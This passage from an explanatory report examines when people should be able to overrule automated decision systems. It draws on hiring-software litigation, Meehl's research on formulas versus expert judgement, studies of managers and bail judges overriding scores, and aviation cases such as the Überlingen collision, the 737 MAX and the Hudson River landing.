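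The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may argue:

- In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action on age, which applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. She found that they had something in common, namely that Workday's system scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday can contest this after the two sides have exchanged evidence, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains.
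- On 22 June 2026 she allowed the claims under California law and the claim about proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.
- Workday argues that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in early July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the point to the appeals court before the case was over.

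None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. At this stage a judge asks mainly whether the allegations would be unlawful if true.

The evidence will be hard to get. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company need not hand it over. Workday is entitled to take legal advice in private, but the public is left with only the company's word that the tests found no harm, and applicants can't check the results. An employer buying such a tool can at least ask that the contract require independent testing on its own applicants. A later section covers what the law requires of human review, including California's SB 947.

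### The case for automated screening

Employers adopted filters because reviewing every application by hand would take too much time. At five minutes per application, one recruiter would need about two working weeks to review the hospital's 1,000 applicants and more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of full-time work, to review the FAA's 28,000. An employer that gave up screening software would have to hire many more recruiters or choose applicants more crudely, such as by reading only the first 50 applications to arrive.

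People also read applications unfairly. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names. Managers who overrule hiring tests often end up with worse hires, as a later section describes.

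Software trained on biased human decisions can reproduce the bias. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its past admissions files to build a program for sorting applicants, and the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the British Medical Journal's comment that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. Critics of automation often cite this case, but it is just as damaging to the human selectors. Their decisions were the source of the bias, so returning the files to them would not have removed it.

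The most encouraging recent evidence comes from AI interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

Applicants the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, a rise from about 8.7 to 9.7 per cent. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to still be in it after a month. If the AI had simply made weak applicants look good, more of the new hires would probably have left early. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI.

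This is strong evidence that software can collect useful information about applicants, but a person made each decision, so it does not show that software should reject them. The jobs were also entry-level with high turnover, and a month is a short time to judge a hire.

The trial does suggest a way around the cut-off. If an AI interview costs very little, the hospital could offer one to each of the 1,000 applicants, and someone with a gap in her résumé could explain it. But the recruiter would then have one afternoon to review 1,000 interviews instead of 1,000 résumés. If she has the software score the interviews and reads only the top 50, no person will review the other 950.

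## Deciding whether people should be able to overrule the system

The night nurse in the hospital example and the home-care nurses in Arkansas could sometimes have corrected mistakes if they had been allowed to. But researchers have been comparing experts with formulas for about a century, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. An organisation should know this before it gives its staff an override.

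### Meehl's finding

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the question to predictions with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The expert and the formula had to work from the same facts, and Meehl judged both by how often they were right over many cases. He concluded that under those conditions the formula would do at least as well as the expert.

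The earliest study he found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, giving one point for each factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more went on to commit another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on men who had come before the parole board:

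| | Right about men expected to keep parole | Right about men expected to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up points | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

Recht cites two later reviews comparing formulas with experts. The larger covered 136 predictions. Formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, and experts in fewer than 6 per cent. The rest were close to ties. The smaller review covered 48 predictions and favoured the experts in 10 per cent. So experts often match a formula but seldom beat one, and a formula is usually much cheaper to run than a panel of psychiatrists.

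*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an article published 25 years after Meehl's book, presents evidence that formulas beat experts' intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from several numerical factors, even when the formulas weight every factor equally.

Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from judging people by averages. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone who has only the records can't tell which 30, so the best policy is to predict that none will reoffend, which is right 70 times. An official with no other information who tries to pick out the 30 by intuition will be right about 58 times, for 49 of the 70 who don't reoffend and 9 of the 30 who do.

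The same reasoning works for any group of people with identical recorded facts. Let r be the share of the group who reoffend. Let S(p, 1) be the score for making prediction p about someone who reoffends, and S(p, 0) the score for making it about someone who doesn't. The average score for the group is then

r × S(p, 1) + (1 − r) × S(p, 0)

Only r in this expression describes the people themselves, so the only fact about them that affects the best prediction is how often people like them reoffend. Counting past cases is a good way to estimate that rate, provided the future resembles the past.

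Recht warns that formulas lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Meehl's finding therefore supports well-built formulas that are kept up to date, not software with coding errors like those in Arkansas.

### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known example in favour of letting people overrule a formula. Suppose past records show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chances of going close to zero, while a formula with no field for broken legs will still give 90 per cent. Mrs Ortega's breathing tube is likewise an important fact that the procedure has no field for.

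Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they said a case was different. If the experts did worse than the table in those cases, he thought they should be ignored, and he concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word".

The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to see and almost settles the question. Most facts that make a case feel special are weaker evidence. Genuine exceptions are also rare, so even a perceptive expert will raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 cases in 1,000 are real exceptions and the formula is right about the other 980. An expert spots all 20, but also wrongly sees an exception in 5 per cent of the others, which is 49 cases. Only 20 of her 69 exceptions, or 29 per cent, are right.

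A judge may not learn from experience which of her worries are justified. If she jails a man before trial because something about him worried her, he can't reoffend while he is there, so she never finds out whether she was right. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju studied these decisions and concluded that a key problem was that judges responded to noise as if it were signal.

### Managers who hired against a test

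In Meehl's comparisons, as in the Zurich experiment on maths scores, the person and the formula had the same information. Staff in real organisations often have information that the formula lacks, so we might expect them to do better. Two large studies looked at people who had such extra information.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers also had résumés and interviews. The firms encouraged them to consider the rating but didn't require them to follow it. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires from about 400,000 applicants.

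The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half the workers left within 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so early departures were expensive. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25 per cent, even though managers could ignore it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was passed over, or hired a red one while a yellow or green one was passed over. Among managers at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful, because then those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

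These managers might have accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised it. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired in a later month. Among these applicants, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows roughly 12 per cent longer. Greens stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

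The firms' records don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. Such refusals probably don't explain the result, because it also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The type of work is a more serious limit, since Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more for skilled and complex jobs. The managers in the study also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

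### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 of them in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, judges there must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. A points-based algorithm estimated that risk and recommended release or detention.

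The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overruled 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain them. The judges had information that the algorithm didn't use, including a detailed description of the charges and any concerns noted by the officer who prepared the report.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers could therefore compare judges to estimate how defendants detained by the stricter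 ones would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, so overriding it can improve decisions. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and had similar politics and years of experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

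The better and weaker judges treated the facts in the score in much the same way, which suggests that they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

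Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. The better judges showed no such reaction.

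Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on how the better judges differ from the rest suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence that most judges did badly. Their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court could not simply pick out its best tenth and let only them override the algorithm. For these comparisons, the "better" group included any judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm.

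The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who talked to defendants might learn more, or might only form more misleading impressions.

### Where people improved on the system

The child-welfare workers mentioned earlier had a better record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how these workers screened calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A fault sometimes made the software treat parts of a family's history as zero, so some scores were wrong. The researchers compared the scores the workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

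When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30 per cent if it wasn't. They seem to have been right to investigate the understated cases more often, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

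Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores marked a case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it instead. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked this way, and 57 per cent of those the software had marked by mistake.

They could catch errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is the problem of lost skill again.

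The study mainly compares workers' decisions with the score the same model would have given without the fault. It is therefore good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it doesn't show that they can outperform a model that works properly. The bail study tested whether judges could do that, and most could not. An organisation might reasonably want an override as protection against breakdowns while discouraging staff from using it to second-guess a sound score.

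People may also do better when the system has little data. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* examines a car-parts retailer where a model recommended which parts each shop should stock and a few managers could overrule it. Managers changed about 48 per cent of the recommendations. In 38 per cent of all decisions, they made a change when they probably shouldn't have, so probably only about a fifth of their overrides were improvements.

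But managers' judgement was more valuable for new products, which had little sales history, and for parts with volatile demand. In those cases they could draw on information missing from the model's data, and they predicted changes in sales better than the model did.

Managers did worse when someone put pressure on them. Some of the shops belonged to independent owners, who were careful with their cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers made changes for these shops, 37 per cent of the changes were downward, usually leaving out a part the model had recommended, compared with 7 per cent for the company's own shops. The managers were giving the owners what they wanted, and the shops often went without parts that would probably have sold.

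### The break-even test

Whether an override is worth having depends on how often staff are right and on how much each kind of mistake matters. Let q be the share of overrides that are right, A the harm that a right override averts, B the harm that a wrong one causes, and c the cost of making one, which is mostly staff time. Overriding pays when

qA > (1 − q)B + c

which is the same as q > (B + c) ÷ (A + B).

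With A = 10, B = 4 and c = 1, q must exceed 5 ÷ 14, or about 36 per cent. Staff could then be wrong in most of their overrides and still do more good than harm. Other values give very different answers:

| Situation | A | B | c | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed exception is the worse mistake | 10 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| Both mistakes are equally bad and overriding is free | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
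| Overriding takes a lot of staff time | 10 | 4 | 6 | 71% |
| A wrong override is the worse mistake | 4 | 10 | 1 | 79% |

In the invented hospital at the start, 30 of the doctors' 80 overrides were right, or 37.5 per cent. With the harms in the first row, that is just enough to justify allowing overrides, even though they increased the total number of mistakes. The expert who saw too many broken legs was right 29 per cent of the time, which would not be enough. The parts managers were right about a fifth of the time, which would be too low for every row.

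A single figure for q can also be misleading. The parts managers' overrides were poor overall, but those for new products were probably much better, so the retailer might do well to allow overrides only where sales data are thin. It helps to run the test separately for each type of case, and for the least certain overrides as well as the average one. If a doctor's ten clearest exceptions are nearly all right and her next 30 are mostly wrong, her overrides as a whole may pass the test even though she should have stopped at ten.

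The cost c is easy to underestimate. It should include a share of the time that staff spend on cases they check and then leave alone. Where an organisation limits the number of overrides, using one also leaves one fewer for later cases. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this trade-off, which a later section discusses.

A and B also have to be in the same units, so someone must make a value judgment about how many hours of unnecessary care are as bad as one hour of missing care.

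### What to ask before allowing overrides

An organisation rarely knows q before it lets anyone override the system, but it can ask questions that help predict whether q will be high enough.

Asking staff for examples is a good way to check whether they know something the system does not. The night nurse can point to a breathing tube and an absent colleague. A doctor who says that Mr Hale is young, when age is already in the score, is only giving age a different weight, and formulas tend to make that kind of judgement better. Staff may lose this advantage as systems improve. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so a note that only a person could once use may become an input. Feeding Australian assessors' written notes into the funding formula might remove some of the need for an override, although someone would have to test that first.

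Expertise matters as well as information. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports that studies have fairly consistently found that a person using a decision aid does no better than the better of the person alone and the aid alone. Less knowledgeable people who use an aid can do worse than full automation, while experts gain little from having one. An organisation may therefore want to let only some staff overrule the system.

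The decision depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone. If the system's errors are easy to reverse on appeal, A is small and there is less reason to let staff step in beforehand. If a wrong override can't be reversed, B is large. For example, a pilot who wrongly ignores a collision-avoidance command may have no chance to correct the mistake (a later section covers this case).

Whether staff should be able to overrule the system depends partly on how soon they find out whether they were right. A nurse who chooses which of two patients goes to the high-dependency unit can see by morning how both are doing. The hiring managers usually didn't work with the people they chose, and a judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. People in that position can become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. If the work doesn't provide feedback,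 the organisation has to collect the results and show them to staff.

To judge whether overrides would allow favouritism, it helps to ask who gains from an override and whether that person can put pressure on whoever decides. The shop owners could, and so can a patient's relative who knows the consultant. Favouritism lowers q. It may also lead people who see others getting special treatment to stop trusting the procedure, a harm that q doesn't capture.

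For Australia's home-care assessors, the answers mostly favour an override. Assessors talk to the person and often see the home, and the government can later reduce a level that is too high. But feedback is slow, and the regional differences under the old system are a reason to doubt assessors' judgement. Since A is probably much larger than B, assessors wouldn't have to be right very often for overrides to be worthwhile, but we don't yet know how often they would be right.

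### The case for individual consideration

Under the break-even test, an override is worth having only if it leads to better results. Some people would reject that standard for decisions such as jailing a defendant or cutting a disabled woman's care. They would say that the person affected is owed a decision by someone who has looked at their circumstances and can act on them, even if such decisions are no more accurate on average than the system's.

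The psychologist Gordon Allport made part of this case in 1942, in a passage that Meehl quoted. Allport argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. That delinquent will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. On this view, a judge who detains him because of the 80 per cent is holding him responsible for what other people did. Recht makes the related point that the average matters to the agency running the system, but the person affected cares more about what happens to her, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the statistics leave out.

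Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist and early advocate of randomised trials, made the main objection in 1952. He wrote that if every patient is unique, the doctor has no more to go on than the statistician, because the doctor also chooses a treatment based on what happened to earlier patients. She may be relying on only two or three of them. A judge who decides each case individually also generalises from other people, but from fewer of them and less carefully than a statistician would. The judges who detained defendants after hearing about a stranger's violent crime did decide each case individually, but they based their decisions partly on what someone else had done.

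Hill's objection defeats the idea that individual judgement avoids generalising about people. It is weaker against the claim that a person should be able to put her case to someone who can act on it, since that claim is about how to treat her, not how to predict what she will do. But this kind of respect has to be weighed against the claims of the people it may harm. If judges are less accurate than a score, some defendants will stay in jail who would have gone home under the score, and others will go free and harm someone. Human review also takes longer. Meyer contrasts an algorithm that can process thousands of credit applications an hour with a person who needs several minutes for each, and asks how much efficiency is worth giving up to have someone look.

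The argument for individual consideration is strongest when the decision is grave and the loss of accuracy is small. The loss may often be small, since nearly half of the comparisons in the larger review were close to ties. The argument is weak for a routine credit application, and weaker still where staff are clearly less accurate than the score. A court could address both sides by hearing every defendant but letting the judge depart from the score only because of a fact about that defendant that the score leaves out, which would rule out departures based on a stranger's crime.

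## Time-critical decisions: rules, automation and pilot authority

Pilots sometimes have less than a minute to choose between a rule, a machine's command and their own judgement, whereas a bail judge who is unsure about a defendant can ask another question. Accident investigators can later reconstruct the pilots' choice almost second by second. Their reports on a mid-air collision, two crashes of the same new airliner model and a landing on a river point to different answers about whether the rule, the machine or the pilot should have final authority.

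### The collision at Überlingen

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. It uses signals from nearby aircraft to work out their distance, direction and height, and recalculates every second how soon they will be closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency (BFU), gives the warning times at cruising height. Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest point and should get ready. At 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend".

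If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The higher aircraft normally climbs, so that their paths don't cross.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were both flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower.

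| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | Flies level |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew begin to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descends |
| 21:35:10 | Descends | TCAS commands a faster descent |
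| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew keep descending | Descends |
| 21:35:32 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS can reverse its commands if a crew does the opposite of what it was told to do, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its commands.

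The Tupolev's crew would probably have been safe if they had ignored both instructions. Descending at the rate TCAS first commanded, the Boeing would have been roughly 700 feet below its original height when the two aircraft's paths crossed.

### Why one crew followed the controller

The controller told the crew to descend before TCAS issued its command. He sounded urgent and mentioned crossing traffic, which the crew had already seen. When TCAS then commanded a climb, the co-pilot said "It says climb", and the captain replied "He is guiding us down". The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

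The controller could not see the whole situation, although the captain had reason to think he could. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. The telephone system was faulty, and controllers in Karlsruhe who had noticed the danger tried eleven times to call him. TCAS did not send its commands to the ground, so he did not know that he was contradicting one. He then turned to a third aircraft and missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending.

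The captain's manuals were also unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. One passage in the Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, was no clearer. Its operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement, while its training guidance, which ICAO (2002) quoted in a letter to governments after the crash, favoured TCAS over a conflicting instruction. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, both crews followed their own countries' standard procedures.

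Practice might have helped more than better wording. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised responding to its commands in a simulator. The co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody pursued the question.

Aviation authorities had evidence of the danger before the Überlingen collision. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 in which, as at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and a crew did the opposite of what TCAS instructed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin includes another case of a controller contradicting TCAS.

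### The rule after Überlingen

ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003) requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may decline to follow the advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over it. Seeing another aircraft is not a good reason to disregard the advisory, because it may not be the aircraft that triggered it.

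TCAS has better data than a controller, which is one reason to trust it. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. But better radar would not have solved the problem at Überlingen. Either aircraft could safely have climbed or descended, provided the other did the opposite, and the crews had no time to arrange that between themselves. The Boeing's captain descended expecting any other aircraft with TCAS to climb.

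Discretion is dangerous when two people have to coordinate but can't consult each other, because each may make a sensible choice and the two choices together may still cause a disaster. By the break-even test from the previous section, a pilot would need to be almost certain before going against TCAS, because a wrong override can kill everyone on both aircraft. The BFU accepts in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but says they have no better basis for it than TCAS can give them.

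ICAO nevertheless kept its clause on the pilot's best judgement. The two provisions are compatible if a pilot may decline a command but may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. For example, a pilot near the aircraft's maximum height may be unable to climb as fast as TCAS commands. A safety notice reported by FlightGlobal advises pilots in that case to climb at least a little and not to descend. The other aircraft's manoeuvre can then still create some distance between them.

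### The Boeing 737 MAX

Following the automation at Überlingen would have saved both aircraft, but pilots of the 737 MAX needed a way to stop the automation because it was itself the danger.

The Independent explains that the Boeing 737 MAX had bigger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it flew. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became dangerously high. The original design relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, so if the sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down even when the angle was safe.

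This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. But the sensor reading was still wrong, so MCAS started again about five seconds after they released the switch. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

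Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, calls it an undisclosed system. According to Albright (2019), a pilot who wrote a case study of the crash, Boeing assumed that crews would handle a malfunction as they would a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser when it should have stopped. The remedy was to disconnect the motor by flipping two cut-out switches near the pilots' seats.

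MCAS was harder to recognise because it kept stopping and starting, while the same faulty sensor set off other warnings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were incorrect.

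The evening before, another crew on the same aircraft had used the switches against the same fault and landed safely. Their success supports Albright's warning that putting all the blame on Boeing could obscure the need for better pilot training. But that crew's entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, nobody fixed the fault, and the next crew had to work it out again. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, so neither the design nor the training explains the crash on its own.

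After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the cut-out switches if the same thing happened again. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the motor that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up. The pilots could still try to do this with a hand wheel, but the engines were near take-off power and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

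Critics of the crew point out that reducing power would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the crew had to think of that while handling several warnings close to the ground. The switches worked as an override only if the crew recognised the fault early, while the aircraft was still slow enough for them to turn the wheel by hand. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event, and never push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes make the crew's task much easier than extra instructions in the manual would have.

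Automation can also take control in an emergency and leave pilots a workable way to take it back. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Garmin Autoland system took over and landed it near Denver. The system is mainly for incapacitated pilots, but the two on board were conscious. According to the operator, they chose to leave it on and were ready to intervene. Autoland was a default in the sense used for the hospital bed, because it would land the aircraft unless the pilots pressed a button to cancel it.

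### Flight 1549 and the wrong checklist

US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above the ground on 15 January 2009, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. The Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The crew's checklist for a double engine failure was the most applicable one they had, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). But Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered writing one for low altitude.

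The checklist was three pages long. One step called for 300 knots, the best speed for restarting the engines, but the aircraft never got above 214 after the bird strike. "We don't have that," said the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles. Other steps told the crew to wait 30 seconds, though they had little more than 200 seconds in all. The crew got through most of the first part of the checklist, but the instructions for landing on water were in the third.

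Airbus added those instructions to the checklist in 2005 because crews had said it was hard to switch from one procedure to another in an emergency. The combined checklist suited a crew with 20 minutes to glide but was too long for one with only three.

Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, about ten seconds after the bird strike. This was the eleventh step in the first part of the checklist, and the crew never got beyond the ninth. The NTSB found that starting it early was critical because it kept the electricity on and preserved the flight computers' protection against a stall.

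Skiles worked through the checklist and tried to restart the engines while Sullenberger flew and looked for somewhere to land. Returning to LaGuardia might have been possible in theory. In simulator tests, pilots who immediately turned back to an airport reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. When one pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the attempt failed. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

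Leaving the checklist unfinished had a drawback, because the crew did not reach the second part, which gave the speed to fly if the engines would not restart. Sullenberger thought he was flying at about that speed, but he was slower for most of the descent. The NTSB found that the low speed contributed to a hard landing and damage to the fuselage, and attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload. Sullenberger's judgement was excellent on the most important decisions, but a shorter checklist that gave him the right speed in time could still have helped.

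The NTSB therefore recommended a new checklist for low-altitude failures and guidelines for designing emergency checklists. The guidelines would cover the order of critical items and "opt outs or gates" so that crews don't get stuck in an inappropriate procedure.

### Procedures as commands and as resources

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) contrasts two views of procedures. The first treats a procedure as a command to be followed by rote. On this view, experts have worked out the safest way to do the job, and accidents happen when people depart from it. The second treats a procedure as a resource for action, and applying it takes thought. The procedure records what others have learned but can't specify every situation in which it applies, so people need skill to judge when and how to use it.

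Sullenberger and Skiles used their checklist as a resource rather than a command. They followed the steps that fitted their situation, started the auxiliary power unit early and skipped a speed they couldn't reach. If they had followed the checklist in order, they would have had to complete ten other steps before starting the unit, and would have run out of time.

Dekker describes a double bind in which people can fail to adapt procedures when they need to, or adapt them and make things worse, and may be blamed either way. He recommends that organisations study the gap between their procedures and what staff actually do, and train people to judge when adapting is safe, rather than leave them to adapt whenever they think best.

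Überlingen shows why that training has to include the reason for a rule. Sullenberger could safely change when the crew of Flight 1549 started the auxiliary power unit because nobody else was relying on the timing. A TCAS command works only if the other crew can count on it being followed. A pilot who knows this can use judgment in applying most of a manual and still obey TCAS commands.

### The pilot's emergency authority

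American law explicitly allows pilots to depart from rules in an emergency. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required". "This part" means the general operating and flight rules, not every law. The pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

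This short rule answers five questions that an exception clause often leaves open:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may depart from the rules? | The pilot in command |
| When? | In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action |
| How far? | Only as far as the emergency requires |
| Who must approve it first? | Nobody |
| Who can ask for an explanation? | The FAA, afterwards |

The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) tells pilots who depart from an air traffic control clearance to notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The written explanation can come later, but controllers need to know straight away because other aircraft may be relying on the original clearance.

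A pilot's authority to depart from a rule doesn't make the departure wise. A pilot who descends against a TCAS command might have a legal defence but could still hit the other aircraft.

### What transfers to office decisions

An office can copy the rule's structure for its urgent cases. In the hospital example, the policy could give the duty doctor authority to change the order at once if a ward can't keep a patient safe that night, and ask her to explain the change in the morning. A home-care agency could let an assessor arrange temporary help the same day for a man who can't get out of bed, while someone reconsiders his funding level.

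Most office decisions allow more time than an emergency in flight. A recruiter who doubts a rejection can ask a colleague before it goes out, and a benefits officer can usually telephone the claimant. When there is time to escalate a decision, letting one person act alone gives up a second opinion for little gain.

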